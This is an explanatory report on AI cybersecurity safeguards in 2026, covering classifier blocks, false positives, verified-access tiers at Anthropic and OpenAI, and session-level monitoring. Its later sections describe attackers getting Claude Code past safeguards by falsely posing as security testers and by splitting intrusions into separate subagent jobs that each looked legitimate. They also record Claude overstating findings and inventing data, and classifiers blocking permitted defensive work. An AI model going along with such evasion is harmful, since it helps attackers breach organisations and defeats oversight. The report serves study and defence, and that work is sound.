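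The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic tested other models and reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had reached only its safety margin, where the work was routine and defensive.

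This is Anthropic's own account of an incident that had taken its best model off the market, though outsiders could test its claim about other models. Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. But the tests concern what the researchers obtained, and the government may have worried more about what else the same method could obtain.

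Soon after the suspension ended, Anthropic proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks, which it had drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale considers how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools has a severity of zero, whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is a model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could detect the flaw. Now every scanner detects it, so the same output gives an attacker nothing new. If Anthropic's comparison is correct, the Amazon finding would also seem to score zero, though the scale came after the incident and Anthropic helped to write it.

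The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic lists debugging as a benign use, so users doing benign work were being flagged in order to block a technique that the company considered low-risk. 9to5Google's *Claude Fable 5 is making a dramatic return with ‘extraordinarily strong’ safeguards* suggested that the returning model might be "Opus 4.8 in a mask". That was an exaggeration for most work, since Fable 5 still answered the requests that its classifiers did not flag, but it was close to the truth for someone whose project kept triggering them.

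### Source code and compiled programs

On 24 July, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 with nearly the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5. The important exception, Anthropic explains, is that any user may ask Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, though the classifiers still block the same search in compiled binaries. Fable 5.1 follows the same rule. Opus 5 is also the default model on the Claude Max subscription, according to *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, so the exception reached many people who would never apply for special access.

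Programmers write source code in a language such as C, and a compiler translates it into a binary, a file of instructions that the processor can run. The binary is much harder to read because the translation removes the comments and usually most of the names. Companies that sell software often give customers only the binary. Someone who has the source code of a commercial program is therefore likely to work for the company that makes it and to be able to fix the bugs, while an outsider who wants to attack the program usually has to study the binary.

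The distinction is practical because a provider can usually see whether the agent is reading C or machine instructions. Who owns the program and what the user intends to do with a bug matter more, but the provider can't see either. The distinction is also easier to apply than the rule on Anthropic's published list for Fable 5, which blocks searching for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find. To apply that rule, a classifier would have to judge how hard a bug is to find before anyone has found it, and the answer changes whenever another company releases a better model.

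However, the distinction is a poor measure of harm for open-source software, because anyone can read the code. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that in February, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting. A library is code that other programs reuse, so one flaw may affect thousands of products. A maintainer who finds a flaw can publish a fix and an attacker can keep it secret, but their sessions may look the same until one of them acts on the result.

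Anthropic argued at the time that defenders should use these abilities to secure as much code as possible while they still had the chance. It also notes that the security community has long considered finding and responsibly disclosing vulnerabilities to be beneficial on balance. The argument is persuasive for maintainers who can fix their software quickly, but weaker for devices that rarely receive updates, because an attacker can study a published fix to find the flaw and then attack devices that still lack the fix. Anthropic gives this use of patches as a reason for continuing to block the automatic creation of exploits.

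Legitimate users also need to examine binaries. A bank may want to check a program it has bought before installing it, and a hospital may own a scanner whose manufacturer no longer exists. The owner of a Samsung television who wants to remove advertisements has only the compiled software. Anthropic accepts that some searches for weaknesses in binaries are innocent but blocks them anyway. It classes the reverse engineering of malware as benign. Since malware usually arrives as a binary, the classifier has to distinguish an analyst working out what a malicious program does from someone looking for weaknesses in an ordinary one.

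Suppose 100,000 sessions involve a search for vulnerabilities, and 100 of them are malicious. Half of the malicious sessions examine binaries, compared with 5% of the honest ones. Binaries are then ten times as common in malicious sessions as in honest ones, which makes them a fairly strong signal. Yet blocking all searches of binaries would stop 50 malicious sessions and 4,995 honest ones, so 99% of the blocked sessions would be honest. The other 50 malicious sessions would continue because they use source code. A rule that also blocked source code would stop all 100, but it would interrupt 99,900 honest sessions, twenty times as many. Anthropic's exception is a reasonable trade if exploits remain difficult to produce.

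Whether they do depends on the model. Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but weaker at exploiting them. In Anthropic's test on open-source projects, Opus 5 caused at least a crash in 79.4% of targets, compared with 80.0% for Mythos 5. It reached the highest grade, taking control of what the program does next, on 4 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. In the Firefox test, Opus 5 produced working exploits in 52.4% of attempts without safeguards, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5. But that is still about six times the rate of Opus 4.8, so its relative weakness offers limited protection. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic avoided training Opus 5 on offensive cyber tasks and attributes the gains to general improvements.

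There is even less reason to rely on Fable 5.1 being unable to write exploits, since the underlying model produced them in 98.0% of attempts in the Firefox test. A user may ask it to find a flaw in source code, and only the safeguards prevent it from then writing an exploit for that flaw. This may be why Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 than for Opus 5. However, defenders often want a small demonstration that a bug is real before they spend days fixing it, and the classifier is more likely to block a demonstration the closer it comes to a working attack.

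### Company measurements and user complaints

Anthropic's published figures suggest that wrong blocks have become much less common since July, but those figures measure several different things. The figure of under 5% of sessions that Anthropic gave at Fable 5's launch counts both correct flags and false positives, and isn't limited to cybersecurity.

According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic expected its classifiers to intervene about 85% less often on Opus 5 than on Fable 5. Part of the drop comes from a change in the rules. thezvi points out in *Claude Opus 5* that the classifiers now allow source code analysis they would previously have blocked. Fewer interventions help people who search their own programs for bugs, whatever the reason for the drop, but the figure doesn't show that the classifiers have become 85% better at recognising harmless work.

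Kelly, writing on a software vendor's blog, quotes Anthropic as telling Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session on average with Fable 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) also describes the figure as a reduction in interventions, but ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* describes it as a reduction in false positives. The two reductions can differ. Suppose that 10 of every 100 interventions had been correct, and the new version kept all 10 and removed 60 of the 90 wrong ones. Interventions would have fallen by 60% and false positives by 67%, but 30 of the remaining 40 interventions would still be wrong.

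It is also unclear whether the quoted comparison is with Fable 5's safeguards at launch or with the July version, which flagged more routine coding. If it is with the July version, part of the improvement only reverses what the redeployment had made worse. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic expects significantly fewer false positives than with Fable 5 at launch, but gives no percentage for that comparison. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports an 85% cut in fallbacks, but that figure concerns biology and is unrelated to the 85% for Opus 5.

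Anthropic also measured false positives more directly. It sampled cyber-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, had an LLM judge which sessions were purely defensive, and compared how often each model's safeguards blocked those sessions. Opus 5's and Fable 5.1's safeguards both blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's, and Opus 5's blocked the fewest of the three. These comparisons are more informative than a count of interventions because they include only work that should have been allowed.

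These measurements still have weaknesses. The LLM that judged the sessions can make the same mistakes as the LLM that blocks them, especially if both learned from similar examples. The sample also came from people who were using the older models, and some of the users most frustrated in April may already have left. Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have repeated the measurements. An independent test would be difficult to arrange because it would need real sessions, which contain customers' private code. Anthropic's own work on errors depends on such data, and Forrester lists reducing false positives among the company's reasons for keeping customers' traffic for 30 days.

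Anthropic and its customers also count different things as errors. In the system card for Fable 5.1, a false positive is a block on something that the classifier isn't meant to block. If an authorised penetration tester asks for help and the classifier blocks the request as intended, the block doesn't count as a false positive, although it is one from the tester's point of view. Anthropic's measure therefore understates how often honest users are blocked, and most of the uncounted blocks affect security professionals.

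User complaints provide examples of these cases but little evidence of how common they are. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. He has a commercial interest in people using more than one model, but he is also in a good position to notice when they switch. Anthropic told Axios in June that it had begun with conservative safeguards and would improve them over time. It charges for blocked requests in the categories with the lowest false positive rates but not for blocked cyber requests, which suggests that it still makes many of its mistakes in cybersecurity.

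## Identity checks and rerouting in Codex and Claude

A classifier has no access to a penetration tester's contract, so OpenAI decided to check the person as well as the request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes this approach, called trusted access, in which a provider loosens restrictions for users whose identity or purpose it has verified. OpenAI introduced it for cybersecurity in February 2026, and Anthropic started its own programme in April.

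### Rerouting to an older model

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February and treated it as its first model with high cybersecurity capability because the company couldn't rule out that it had reached that level. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) divides security requests into low-risk dual use (such as teaching material), high-risk dual use (such as complex exploits or large-scale scanning), and harmful actions (such as stealing passwords from someone else's system). OpenAI prohibits harmful actions for everyone and limits high-risk work to users it trusts. At first it trusted anyone who logged in, but people who did high-risk work often had to verify their identity to keep access.

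OpenAI used a fast classifier to pick out traffic related to cybersecurity, then a slower reasoning model to categorize it. It used the results to send some high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2 and to find accounts that needed investigation.

OpenAI tested the reasoning model on deliberately difficult examples, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. The reasoning model caught 77.8% of the high-risk or harmful user prompts, but only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged were in those categories, a measure called precision. For the coding model's answers, it caught 88.8%, with a precision of 24.1%. Precision in daily use could be higher, because ordinary requests are easier to classify, or lower, because high-risk ones are rarer. OpenAI accepted the low precision to miss fewer dangerous requests. Even so, outside testers found 132 exchanges that the monitor should have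 blocked but didn't.

OpenAI also tracked each account's risk over time, recording strikes for suspicious activity and sending serious cases to expert reviewers. It could warn the user, restrict the account's access to advanced cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. OpenAI described this enforcement as relatively coarse and expected the monitors to flag some valuable work. Trusted access was meant to help people doing that work regain their access.

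### Wrong flags in the first weeks

OpenAI acknowledged in *Cyber Safety*, a help page for developers, that it might flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. It expected rerouting to affect a very small portion of traffic but gave no figure. Users could report a mistake by using a command in Codex, or verify their identity to get GPT-5.3-Codex back. Because many checks applied to accounts rather than individual requests, an honest developer could lose the better model for unrelated work too. OpenAI planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases because it recognised that verification would not suit everyone.

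Some users did not know that the model had changed. At first, only a test version of Codex's command-line program showed a notice. In the forum post *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a paying customer posted a log from 12 February that listed GPT-5.2 as the model behind an answer. The customer had looked at the logs only because Codex had become slower and felt different. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, another user accused the company of using false alarms to take the model away from people who already had it.

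A handful of posts can't show how common the errors were. Users reported that month that some came from a bug that led OpenAI's system to flag innocent people for cyber abuse. OpenAI apparently fixed it, and most of those affected could keep using the model without doing anything. An identity check is a reasonable remedy when a classifier lacks context that the user can supply, but a poor one for a bug, because the user has to hand over a passport to correct the company's mistake.

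### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* describes the three levels of access OpenAI had by May. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Verified defenders could use GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access, which refused defensive work less often. A small group responsible for critical infrastructure could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less but did not intend to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

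In August, OpenAI replaced these levels with two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for advanced testing and exploit development. Blue removed the classifiers' blocks but not the refusals the model had learned in training. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test with advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them without approval and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had completed 57.3%, so even the most trusted users had often met refusals.

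According to OpenAI, as of 30 November, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and several older models, but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, where users need Red for that. GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval as well as Red. Individuals can apply only for Blue, so they benefit least on the most capable models. In August, OpenAI had described both tiers as available to approved individuals. Approved users also have to switch Daybreak on, because it is off by default.

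### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program began with a single level. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes it as a free programme that let professionals do dual-use work on Opus and Sonnet models with fewer interruptions. Separately, Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Mythos models. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic combined the two on 6 October. The table lists the main conditions as of early December, taken from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

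| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government |
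| Evidence | Identity document or business registration, description of the work | Also proof of professional testing, such as certifications | Also authority to test such systems, and work that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

All three tiers include Mythos models. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. OpenAI puts more weight on permission, forbidding dual-use work done with malicious intent, without authorisation or beyond what the owner has authorised.

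Anthropic tested the tiers on CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out an attack in several stages. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten challenges. Without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 (68%). This is close to its 67.6% success rate without any safeguards, as reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

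On this benchmark, Red Team Access removes practically every obstacle except the model's own limits. Defense Access isn't supposed to cover whole attacks, so its 46 blocks don't show excessive caution, and the four successes look more like attacks that should have been blocked. A test of the work that Defense Access does cover, such as malware analysis, would be more useful to a hospital's security team, since Anthropic warns that its classifiers may still block some of that work.

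### One request in both systems

Suppose a company asks one of its testers to check a web server for a published flaw in React Server Components, part of a popular toolkit for building websites. The flaw lets an attacker run commands on the server. The tester asks a coding agent to write an exploit and use it to run `uname`, which prints the name of the operating system. The command is harmless, but if it works, an attacker could run others.

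OpenAI used almost the same example in May to compare its access levels. When an unapproved user asked for an exploit, either the system flagged the request or GPT-5.5 offered safer help, such as a program that checks whether the server has an affected version installed. With Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but it would not attack a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the attack on the live address and confirmed that it worked on a local copy. The prompt gave an address but not the owner's name or any proof of permission.

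Claude's published rules lead to similar results. SecurityWeek reports that when Anthropic released Opus 5, its classifiers blocked penetration testing for unverified users, and Claude Code passed those requests to Opus 4.8. Defense Access covers confirming a vulnerability, so it should let the tester try the exploit on a copy of the server. Testing it on the live server falls under Red Team Access.

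| The tester's status | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Safer help, such as a version check | Block or an older model's answer |
| Verified for defence | Exploit for a test server | Probably an exploit for a test server |
| Verified for testing, with permission | Live test | Live test |
| Verified for testing, without permission | Against the rules, but the request may look the same | Against the rules, but the request may look the same |

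The last row is the difficult case because the tester's account and tier stay the same if she types in a competitor's address instead of her employer's, and the wording of her request may too. The agent might detect a problem if the project lists permitted addresses and this one isn't among them, but otherwise the attack could go ahead.

Verification still helps after a user is approved. Both companies monitor these users and can withdraw their access. A tester who has shown her passport can't easily return under another name, and she knows the provider could identify her. This should deter someone with a career to lose, but not someone using a stolen account.

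Anthropic's ordinary approval covers only an organisation's own systems, so an outside testing firm needs separate approval to use Claude for clients. OpenAI allows approved users to test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, but these users may not give their clients access. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a partner programme for companies that want to use the models in security products and client work.

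### Identity, profession, authorisation and intent

A passport and a live selfie are good evidence of who the user is. For an organisation, Anthropic asks for the legal name, address and registration number. None of this shows whether the user works in security.

Checking someone's profession requires other evidence. For Red Team Access, an established testing firm can show a recent credit for reporting a vulnerability or a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, at least two certified testers, and a document or client reference from recent work. This is fairly strong evidence that the firm does penetration testing, but a real tester can still attack a server they don't have permission to test.

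Authorisation means the owner's permission for a particular test. Anthropic requires in-house and government teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. OpenAI relies partly on legal attestations, in which applicants formally promise to follow the rules. These are promises about future tests. A redacted contract from an earlier test is evidence that a previous client gave permission, but it doesn't show that the owner of the current target has done so.

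A provider could check some permissions directly. Before a live test, it could give the tester a random code and ask the server's owner to publish it in the domain's DNS settings. Companies that issue website security certificates already use this method to check who controls a domain. It wouldn't work well for internal machines without a public name, and a company that rents its server may also need the hosting company's consent. But unlike a passport check, it would stop the tester from attacking the competitor in the example.

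None of these checks establishes a user's intent. An employee with a real job and permission to test a database may still plan to sell the data. Anthropic's ban on requests with stated malicious intent applies only when users reveal their plans.

### What a check adds to a classifier

Identity checks can tell users apart even when their requests are identical. In an invented example, 10,000 people ask for help with a live penetration test, and 100 of them are criminals. Eighty percent of the honest users pass verification, but only 5% of the criminals do, by using false papers or stolen accounts.

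| | Honest users | Criminals | Criminal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 9,900 | 100 | 1% |
| Verified | 7,920 | 5 | 0.06% |
| Unverified | 1,980 | 95 | 4.6% |

By the rule in the previous section, if helping a criminal is 100 times as bad as blocking an honest user, the provider should block any group with more than about 1% criminals. It should therefore help the verified users and block the rest.

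More capable models need stronger identity checks. If helping a criminal is 100 times as bad as refusing a legitimate user, helping verified users would be worthwhile even if 79 of the 100 criminals passed the check. If a stronger model makes helping a criminal 1,000 times as bad as refusing a legitimate user, the limit falls to seven. This is a good argument for tiers, with a quick check for malware analysis and a long one for attacks on power grids.

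Verification also concentrates the remaining errors on the 1,980 honest people who lack approval. Some of them haven't applied, but others can't qualify.

### People the checks leave out

Access rules can exclude students who are doing legitimate security work. teiss' *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* reports that Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, gave a college student looking for vulnerabilities in a software package as an example of someone Fable 5 would refuse. Anthropic has since relaxed that rule for source code, so the student could now do that search with Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. But Help Net Security describes Defense Access as open to individual researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities, which a beginner doesn't have. OpenAI refuses Daybreak to anyone under 18, including teenagers who legitimately earn money by reporting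 bugs.

Independent researchers can get the defensive tier from either company but cannot apply as individuals for the offensive one. OpenAI and Anthropic could reasonably argue that an organisation has more to lose and can supervise its staff, though this argument is weaker for a researcher with twenty published vulnerabilities than for an unknown applicant. Registering a firm may help, since Anthropic accepts a recent vulnerability credit in the firm's own name, but a new one-person firm without one would fail the test for small firms.

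*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes another route for these users. It argues that direct access to a model is riskier than access to a fixed kind of output, such as a patch. Anthropic's Claude Security product therefore lets Mythos 5 scan a customer's code and return a list of flaws, but doesn't let the customer ask the model for an exploit. This works well for someone who only wants to repair software, but Anthropic launched it for customers on its Enterprise plan, which few students or independent researchers have.

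A user's country also affects access. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and the US government takes part in reviewing applicants for Specialized Access, which may discourage a foreign power company from describing its weak points. In June, Anthropic had to suspend two models for everyone because it couldn't verify users' nationality. Passport checks might have avoided suspending the models for everyone, but only by making it easier to exclude foreign users.

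Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raises the broader concern that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. A security firm that waits months for approval may lose clients to a rival that was approved immediately. The companies publish their requirements, which somewhat limits favouritism. However, Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely, a judgement that is hard for a rejected firm to dispute.

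### Stolen accounts, privacy and delays

Verification makes an account more valuable to steal, because the thief also gets the looser restrictions. Both companies have responded with stricter login rules. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key, a small device that helps prove the account holder is the one logging in. Anthropic requires organisations with Defense Access to replace their API keys, which work like passwords for software, at least every seven days. From 15 December it will no longer accept long-lived keys. These rules should stop many thefts, but they can't stop an approved employee from misusing an account, or a criminal from controlling a computer on which the employee has already logged in.

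The rules also create work and some risk for honest users. OpenAI warns that a Daybreak user who loses every key and recovery code may permanently lose the account.

Privacy is a harder problem for people who test other people's systems. Besides an identity document, Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in the programme except some organisations. A tester's session may contain a detailed description of how to break into a client's network, and the client may not want a copy on anyone else's servers. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in storage they control. OpenAI handles retention separately from Daybreak, and approval for Daybreak doesn't include zero retention. Neither arrangement helps a researcher who works under a pseudonym and doesn't want to submit an identity document.

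Approval can be quick. A security researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) described being blocked in the morning and approved through Anthropic's programme the same afternoon. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days, which is fine for a planned project but slow for someone whose company is under attack. Red Team applicants wait longer but receive Defense Access in the meantime if they qualify for it. Organisations that expect to need help in an emergency may therefore benefit from applying beforehand.

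A mistake in the verification process can cause a longer delay. In the autumn, OpenAI apologised for a technical error that had removed access from some individual Blue accounts. It asked those users to apply again but didn't promise to restore their access. OpenAI's support staff can't override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it, so an honest applicant may not know what to correct. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days.

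### A credential for machine learning engineers

When an engineer's training script triggers the limits on frontier LLM development, nobody can authorise the work in the way that a server's owner can permit a test or a woman can consent to a model of her own face. This is because Anthropic's concern is the danger that a more capable language model poses to the public.

Proof of employment would show whether the engineer works for a known developer of frontier models. A university post or research grant could support a safety researcher's account of a project, but neither would show how large the training run will be.

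A statement from the cloud company that rents out the processors might be more useful. The company could confirm, for example, that a customer has access to no more than 64 processors for the next three months. That would clearly distinguish a student's model from a run on 40,000 processors. It would not identify a frontier developer's employee who is testing an idea on a small model, so an AI provider would probably want proof of employment as well. The cloud company would also have to disclose something about its customer's business, and the customer could rent more processors elsewhere.

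Neither company appears to offer such a credential. OpenAI's Daybreak is for cybersecurity, and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program changes only the cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes verification programmes that give vetted organisations access, but for research in cybersecurity and the life sciences. An engineer who trips the frontier LLM safeguard by mistake can report the error or continue with Opus, but has no document to send to get the restriction lifted.

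## Attacks run through Claude Code and monitors that read whole sessions

In 2025, a criminal and an espionage group each told Claude Code that they were security testers, then used it to break into other organisations' networks. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had yet begun verifying people for security work. Many of the requests could have come from a real tester, and the misuse was easier to recognise from a series of requests than from any one of them. Session-level monitors try to catch such misuse by reading a session's requests together.

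### The extortion case of August 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who targeted at least 17 organisations in about a month, stole data and threatened to publish it. The targets included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Ransom demands started at $75,000 and sometimes exceeded $500,000.

Claude Code did much of the work. It scanned thousands of VPN endpoints, which staff use to connect to a company's network from outside, and helped the criminal break in and collect passwords. It then sorted the stolen records, used financial data to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Anthropic doesn't say what percentage of the work Claude Code did. Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to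 OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. But in November, Anthropic wrote that people had been directing the operation. Both could be true if the criminal set the goals and left most of the steps to Claude, though "end-to-end" suggests Claude was more independent than that.

The criminal kept standing instructions in a file that Claude Code used as context throughout the operation. In the file, the criminal claimed to be doing security testing under official support contracts, but also set out attack methods and priorities for choosing victims. A real testing firm might keep a similar file listing the addresses its client had permitted it to test, but it would have no use for the ransom note or the plan to sell a victim's data that Claude produced later in the operation.

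Anthropic doesn't explain how it noticed the criminal. It banned the accounts, began developing a classifier for this type of activity, and added a second detection method to its normal enforcement. It also gave partners technical indicators, traces that can help them recognise the same attacker. Anthropic gives no detection rate or false positive rate for either method.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

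In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a larger operation, which it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

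The operators chose the targets and built a framework that passed tasks to Claude Code. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The operators approved the move from surveying a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic estimates that they made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

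Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) write in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that Anthropic found the campaign by joining evidence from separate sessions, but Anthropic's report doesn't confirm this. The company spent the ten days after detection mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims. It then improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

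Speed may have been one of the signs. At its peak, the campaign sent thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected it the next day.) No person could type that fast, but a company running dozens of coding agents in parallel could easily reach that rate.

### Why single requests looked legitimate

The operators falsely claimed to work for real cybersecurity firms and said Claude was helping with defensive tests. This gave Claude an innocent explanation for requests that might otherwise have looked like an intrusion. Real testers also describe their work this way, and in 2025 Claude had no verification tier for checking such claims.

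The framework then removed much of the remaining evidence by dividing each attack into jobs, such as scanning for vulnerabilities, checking whether passwords worked and extracting data, and giving them to separate Claude subagents. Anthropic says each job appeared legitimate in isolation. Administrators also check passwords after moving a system to a new server, for example, and auditors extract records from databases. A classifier that scores requests one at a time has to allow most of this work or block many administrators and auditors.

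The full record is more revealing because it shows that the same operation surveyed an organisation, tried passwords found inside it, copied its databases and sorted the contents by their value to an intelligence service. A tester may do the first two and copy a small sample as proof, but has no reason to sort data by its intelligence value. The number of targets is weaker evidence, since a testing firm may also have 30 clients in several countries.

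### Doubts about the claimed autonomy

Outside researchers questioned how much Claude had done by itself. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* collects their objections. Some had found that agents needed human help to complete tasks with many steps. Others pointed to the low number of successful intrusions and the attackers' use of common open-source tools. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, said the attackers weren't inventing anything new. Anthropic also named no victims and did not explain how it had linked the attackers to China, whose foreign ministry said the country does not support hacking.

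The low success rate is a good reason to doubt how dangerous the campaign was, but it doesn't show that humans did more of the work, because an agent can also fail on its own. The use of familiar tools is consistent with Anthropic's account, which says the attackers' contribution was to connect existing tools to Claude. The missing detail is a more serious problem because outsiders can't repeat the calculation behind the 80 to 90% figure, which Anthropic derived from the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the pattern of activity.

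The share of the work Claude did also shows little about how good that work was. Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally invented data, such as passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. The claim that agents can't manage many steps now looks wrong, since Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in most of its multi-stage attacks on CyScenarioBench with Red Team Access. But that result doesn't establish what an older Claude model did in September 2025.

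### Similar operations in 2026

Anthropic described more such operations in September 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) calls this Anthropic's most detailed account of misuse. The table lists five of the operations, with Anthropic's count of the targets.

| Group | Targets | Work done by AI | Work done by people |
|---|---|---|---|
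| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | More than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Phishing, building tools, parts of the intrusions | Choosing each target |
| GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Many companies; one breach exposed about 200 customers of a software provider | Nearly all the work in that breach | Setting general goals |
| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking espionage | About 50 organisations | Surveying networks and searching for new vulnerabilities around the clock | Directing the intrusions |
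| GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies in four days, after earlier attacks on other businesses | Surveying and attacking in parallel | Setting the scope for each target |
| GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist | 42 organisations and other entities, at least 14 of them breached | Surveying, reviewing code, checking findings | Building and directing the framework |

These cases make it more plausible that agents can run most of a large campaign, but Anthropic, which also published the disputed report, chose them because they were unusual. In every case, people still made important decisions, especially about which targets to attack. Anthropic also warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because a person directed every step in several of the most serious breaches.

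Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, looked for signs that distinguish the most dangerous attackers. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, 80% of which had misused Claude Code. The number of attack techniques an account used was a poor guide to its risk. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques and received the highest possible risk score, 100. The median account used 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. GTG-1002 differed from the others in how its framework chained the techniques together.

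Moving from one machine to another inside a network was a better sign. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts in the study. But administrators also routinely log in from one machine to another. Because the study includes only banned accounts, it can help Anthropic rank attackers but can't show how many honest users do the same things.

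### How a monitor judges a sequence

The most direct way to judge a session is to show the monitor everything so far each time the agent acts, but this can take a lot of computation. If a session has 300 turns and each adds 1,000 tokens, the monitor reads about 45 million tokens, compared with 300,000 if it reads the session once at the end. Reusing earlier calculations reduces the computation but doesn't eliminate it.

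A monitor can read fewer tokens by keeping a running summary. After each turn, it updates a short record of, for example, whose systems the agent is working on, what permission the user has claimed and what the agent has found. If the summary stays at 1,000 tokens, the monitor reads only 600,000 tokens over the same session. But the summary may leave out a detail that becomes important later, such as an address that belongs to another company. Anthropic's hierarchical summarisation has the same weakness.

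A monitor can also combine weak signs without a written summary. Let *r* be how many times more common a sign is in harmful sessions than in legitimate ones. If the signs are independent,

odds after *n* signs = starting odds × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ.

In the earlier invented example, 100 of a million sessions were harmful, so the starting odds were 1 to 9,999. Suppose each sign is five times as common in harmful sessions. After one sign, the probability of harm is only 0.05%. After six, the odds are 15,625 times the starting odds, and the probability is about 61%.

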